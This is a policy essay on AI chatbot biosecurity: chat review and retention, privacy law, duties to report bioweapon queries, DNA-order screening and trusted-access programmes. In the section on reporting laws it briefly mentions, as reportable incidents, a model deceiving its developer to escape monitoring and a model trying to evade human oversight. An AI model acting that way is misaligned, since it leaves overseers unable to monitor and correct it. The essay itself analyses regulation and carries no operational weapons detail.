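People other than safety staff also read chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (September 2026) reported that outside workers were reviewing conversations to evaluate OpenAI's models. The company said it anonymised the chats but acknowledged that some sensitive details might remain. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that under a ruling by Europe's top court, the duty to tell users falls on the company that collects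 the data.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that month. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has endorsed this claim. The contractors were reportedly evaluating models, so their work isn't evidence that anyone has abused safety review. But users can hardly tell the two kinds of review apart. Christakis (2026), in the first part of the study on chatbot privacy, found that users typically cannot work out who may have access to their conversations.

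Companies can also use chats for purposes other than the one they kept them for. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, reads Anthropic's privacy policy as allowing the company to train models on chats flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. A user whose chat is flagged by mistake could therefore lose some control over it as well as some privacy. Companies could easily separate these uses, since they can catch would-be poisoners without training their next general model on a nurse's question about botulism.

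EFF also predicts that people "would be chilled in their use of AI systems" without privacy protections. It gives no measurements, and the size of the effect on biology questions is unknown. The nearest evidence is about businesses, many of which declined to use Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reports in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

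These organisations were protecting confidential material and weren't afraid of looking like terrorists, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a nervous doctoral student would act. It does show that storage alone can put people off. Some of this deterrence is intended, since a company wants people who seek weapons to stop asking. But it may also make a harmless student give up on a question that a determined attacker can put to an open-weight model.

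### Can a company find patterns and keep less?

Anthropic responds to the privacy objection first by limiting its own staff's access. By default, no employee can read the chats that businesses must now let it store. A small group of approved reviewers can open a chat through a controlled process, for example after the software flags it, and every access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. After 30 days, the company deletes chats unless it has flagged them or must keep them by law. These sensible limits protect users from curious employees, but not from a court order for chats that the company hasn't yet deleted.

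Storing queries only briefly also makes slow projects harder to spot. Someone who asks one worrying question a fortnight for six months will ask about 13, but a reviewer with a 30-day window would see two or three at a time. The rest would be kept only if the software had flagged them or the user had left them in the chat history, and a careful user would delete that history.

De-identification, which reassured the judges in the copyright case, is of little use here. Publishers can study how ChatGPT uses news without knowing who wrote each message, but a safety team can't link a question in March to one in June and ban the user without knowing that the same person asked both.

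In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced ways for business customers to hold the chats themselves. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, software looks for patterns across a customer's stored chats and reports only the type and severity of the problem to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff see the text only if the customer shares it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which the customer receives the warnings and its own staff investigate.

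This should work well for a bank or a drug company with one rogue employee, but it works badly if the customer is the problem. A warning to the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research would only have alerted them that the software had detected their activity. The companies can try to screen out such customers by checking eligibility. OpenAI also reserves the right to store and read flagged chats from particular customers when it needs to investigate a severe risk, but it promises to notify them in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to leave.

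If the system catches someone, a provider that has only a label such as "biology, severe" can close the account but can't tell the police much. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, software still has to unlock and read the chats, wherever they are stored, and neither company had published an independent audit when it announced its system. Nor had either company explained whether someone suing the company could obtain logs on a customer's servers.

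People with ordinary subscriptions can't use either system. In May 2026, Meta offered consumers stronger privacy with a WhatsApp mode that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware Meta can't see into. Christakis welcomes the design but acknowledges that a provider can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation. If someone used that mode to plan a poisoning, Meta's staff could not review the chat, and the company would have no transcript to give the police.

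## Should the law require reports, or identity checks like those of DNA sellers?

No American federal law requires an AI company to report a bioweapons query, even if it has the transcript. Federal law targets whoever makes the weapon. Fortune (2026) explains that a 1989 act made it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum penalty of life in prison. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress made it easier to prosecute people who hold dangerous agents, even without explicit proof that they meant to build a weapon. Hiding someone else's felony is also a federal crime, but a company doesn't commit it merely by staying silent.

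After Anthropic's September report, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the country was relying on AI companies to block such weapons voluntarily. According to Common Dreams, he wants Congress to ban the use of AI to create them. That ban wouldn't necessarily require anyone to report a user.

### What may a company tell the police?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from disclosing the contents, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains. An exception for emergencies allows, but doesn't oblige, a provider to give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

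The exception suits a user who has just bought a rifle and named a target. It suits a biological weapon badly because the danger may be months away. The word "imminent" in OpenAI's own rules has the same problem. A second exception covers messages that a provider comes across inadvertently and that seem to concern a crime, but a company that runs a classifier to find such messages would struggle to claim that it found them inadvertently. It could also argue that users consented when they accepted its terms of service. A company that misjudges whether it may disclose messages can face a civil suit, although relying in good faith on a warrant or court order is a defence, according to slides from an introductory Stanford University lecture on American law.

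Nobody has settled whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote its definitions 40 years ago, for email and rented computer storage. Stanford CIS (2026), a law school centre, examined an affidavit in which a Homeland Security agent seemed to treat ChatGPT's prompts and answers as communications under the Act. Lawyers on a panel reported by Perkins Coie also thought many chatbots probably qualify. The main doubt is that part of the Act protects only data a company holds solely to store or process it for the customer, and AI companies often reserve the right to use chats for other purposes. If the Act doesn't apply, companies are freer to give chats to the police voluntarily, and users lose a protection they have for email.

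Congress could fix much of this without requiring providers to report. It could state that the Act covers chatbots, and let providers report credible evidence of a biological weapons project even when the harm is months away.

### Laws that come close

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require reports of dangerous incidents involving AI models. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the state about events such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, or mass harm from a weapon the model helped make. Neither law requires a report when a user asks for a ricin recipe and is refused. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, takes the same approach. According to PYMNTS, it would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

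The European Union has gone further. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place", so it can apply to a plot in its early stages. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor users. A saved chat history seems to count as something a company hosts for a user, but it is less clear that a conversation with the company's own software counts. For the duty to apply, a reviewer would also have to suspect an actual crime, and an alarming question about viruses may not be enough.

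Canada is considering a law partly because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a human-staffed crisis service. Operators would have to tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", for notifying the police, and how often they notified them, which OpenAI doesn't publish. But the bill as introduced doesn't require operators to refer users to the police, and its crisis rule wouldn't catch a careful person who asks technical questions without stating an intention to harm anyone.

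Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal charity, argues in an Epoch Times article that companies would report doubtful cases anyway, because reporting would seem safer than risking fines of up to 3% of global revenue under vague duties. Neilson points out that a company can't interrupt the right chats unless it monitors all of them. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that the bill doesn't require operators to search for harmful content, but software would still have to read every message to notice a threat.

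The government could impose a stricter rule later, because the bill lets it add measures for these situations by regulation. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the bill for leaving so many key issues to regulation. In early December a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable.

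A law can require AI companies to scan and review chats but let them decide whether to ban or report users. California's AB 1988, as introduced in April 2026, would require companion chatbots to scan for signs that users might harm themselves or others (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). After a second sign within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a person had read the exchange. That person could then restart the chat, cancel the account or notify the authorities, depending on the company's policy.

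Lawsuits may push companies towards reporting even if legislatures don't. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more litigation over whether AI companies are liable for chatbot conversations. If British Columbia wins its case over Tumbler Ridge, a company that doesn't report a worrying user will be taking a financial risk.

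### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

The nearest American precedent is the law on reporting child sexual abuse material. A provider that learns of apparent abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. OpenAI's child safety reports show that an AI company can run such a system on a large scale.

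The same law expressly does not require providers to search for the material. One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting for their own purposes. If the government compels a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the search may then require a warrant.

*United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016, shows how this can go wrong. AOL's software recognised one image attached to an email as known abuse material, and AOL forwarded the email to the National Center. An analyst at the Center opened it and looked at all four attachments. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the Center was a government entity or agent and that opening the email was a search, because AOL had examined only one attachment and only by computer. The court did not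 rule that AOL's own scanning was a government search. Ackerman's conviction stood because the courts later found that the Center had acted in good faith.

If Congress ordered AI companies to scan chats for bioweapons, defendants would have a stronger argument than Ackerman's. A court that accepted it could exclude the chats and much of what the police found because of them, and a real attacker might go free. The government could reply that the scans serve public safety rather than ordinary policing. In 1989 the Supreme Court upheld drug tests on railway workers on similar grounds, although it held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to tests that federal rules authorised but did not require. The government's argument would be harder to make if the scan results went directly to the police. Prosecutors probably won't accept the risk of losing a conviction, though someone who cares only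 about stopping an attack may.

These cases also give companies a reason to have a person read a chat before they refer it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed.

The argument depends on users having a right to privacy in chats that a company stores. Best Lawyers, a legal publication, reads the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* decision as supporting that right, because people don't waive their privacy when they give a company data to use its service. It also warns that *Chatrie* alone won't protect a chat log.

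### Two fathers and their sons' photographs

In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on two fathers whom Google had wrongly reported. One, in San Francisco, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs, the company closed his account, and the police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because Google had provided both his email and his phone service. The police also cleared the other father, in Houston, but Google refused to restore either man's account.

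These photographs were new, so Google had to use software to guess what they showed, and then a person had to guess why somebody took them. Most scanning for abuse images instead compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and it rarely makes a mistake. Biology review almost always requires the same kind of guessing as the new photographs did, because there is no library of known criminal questions to match.

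Possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, whereas asking how a virus enters a cell is legal, so a report about a biology query has to rest on a judgement about the user's purpose. The fathers could also show the police their messages to a doctor, while a hobbyist who asked about toxins out of curiosity may have no evidence that the question was innocent.

If the law heavily fined companies for each dangerous user they missed but not for harmless users they reported, companies would send the police cases that their own reviewers doubt. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports in 2024, and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that year that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones. Biology has no equivalent centre where virologists could sort reports before police act on them. If the duty covered only what a company already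 knows, the company could avoid it by reviewing fewer queries.

If lawmakers still want a duty to report, the most defensible version would apply only after a trained person has found evidence of intent, such as a stated wish to kill. It would also protect companies that decide in good faith not to report.

### How a DNA seller checks an order

Companies that make synthetic DNA deal with uncertain intent differently, by finding out who the buyer is. When a laboratory orders a gene online, the seller's software first compares the sequence with those of dangerous germs and toxins. The seller also checks the buyer's name, institution and address, and whether the buyer is on government lists of people it is not allowed to trade with.

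If the sequence matches something dangerous, or the buyer wants it sent to a home address, the seller asks what it is for and may call the buyer's institution to confirm. If doubts remain, the seller should, under American guidance, contact the nearest FBI office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. The industry's main consortium asks members to keep order records for at least eight years.

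Screening by DNA sellers is mostly voluntary in the United States. A 2024 White House framework tied screening to federal research money, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make screening mandatory, as Quartz (2026) reports. At least two DNA makers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed the request, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft AI CEOs urge Congress to require screening* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to require screening in February.

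In September, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supported California's AB 1864, which would make DNA sellers and makers of desktop DNA printers follow federal screening standards. The legislature had passed the bill and sent it to the governor. Days later OpenAI also endorsed three federal bills: the Scale Biology Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Web of Biological Data Act (NDTV, *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats*, 2026). It also supports a provision of the FRONTIER Act requiring independent safety tests of leading companies' models (Reuters, *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain*, 2026). Neither news account reports OpenAI calling for a duty to report chatbot users.

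Screening of DNA orders has been fallible. In a test that the FBI approved, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. After updates, they caught on average 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

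*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that DNA screening has relied heavily on similarity to known threats, but AI can produce a sequence that does the same job and looks different. A good check on the buyer still helps when sequence screening fails. Neither check helps if the buyer orders from abroad, and NTI's *Risky Business* warns that American companies already outsource DNA synthesis to places with minimal safeguards.

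### Is a chat like a DNA order?

| | DNA order | Biology chat |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of customers for a large seller | Hundreds of millions of users for a large provider |
| Who is asking | Usually an institution with a delivery address | Often only an email address |
| What is dangerous | A sequence that software can compare with known threats | A question whose danger depends on its purpose |
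| Distance from a weapon | Physical material, which still needs skilled work | Information, which needs both material and skilled work |

The DNA seller has the easier job in every row of the table. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another study, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but all the tasks were on a computer. These results favour putting the strictest checks where a design becomes a physical molecule. The results are weaker evidence about today's models, and DNA screening can't stop someone from extracting a poison from a plant.

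Checking every chatbot user's identity would also be excessive, since most never ask about virology. The GUARD Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate (2026), would make chatbots verify users' ages, but a user's age doesn't show whether they work on vaccines. DNA sellers' identity checks are a much better model for the small group of users who want detailed help that the public can't get.

### Trusted access

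OpenAI and Anthropic already favour checks of this kind for that group. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a special access programme for life science research, open to vetted customers in areas such as biodefence that already have a business contract with OpenAI. The company considers how they plan to use the model and how well they manage laboratory safety and security. Approved customers get fuller answers on dual-use biology, but the model still refuses to help with weapons and OpenAI still acts against misuse.

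Anthropic's safety policy from the same year allowed it to give trusted users a model with weaker safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and stored logs, offered equivalent protection. So in both programmes, scientists give up some privacy in return for better answers.

The obvious objection is that this favours large, rich institutions. A doctoral student, a three-person company or a hospital laboratory in Kampala may have good reasons to ask about a virus but no business contract. Excluding them could do serious harm, because OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) predicts that AI will help experts identify threats earlier and develop countermeasures, and outbreaks often begin far from rich laboratories. Companies could reduce the unfairness by letting universities, public health agencies or scientific societies vouch for people, and by offering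 an appeal to anyone they turn down. They could also match the checks to the task, so that a student who needs help with one harmless bacterium doesn't have to pass the checks for work on smallpox. None of these measures would help someone whose country a provider refuses to serve.

Applicants also lose their anonymity. A scientist may not want an AI company to know about an unpublished discovery, and a whistleblower at a government laboratory may not want a record linking their name to their questions. This is a good reason to let people ask about ordinary biology without identifying themselves, as both companies largely do.

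Vetting also fails if the wrong person uses the account. Thieves can steal passwords, and Anthropic has found resellers sharing accounts among scientists Anthropic doesn't serve. Providers can require security keys, limit access to an institution's network and look for sudden changes in the questions sent from an account. Those measures work better on a few thousand known accounts than on the general public, because a reviewer who knows that a laboratory studies bird flu can tell when somebody there starts asking about something else.

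Insiders are harder to stop. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, though he died before prosecutors could charge him. Ivins had a legitimate job, an institution to vouch for him and a scientific reason to ask almost anything about anthrax, so he would probably have qualified for trusted access.
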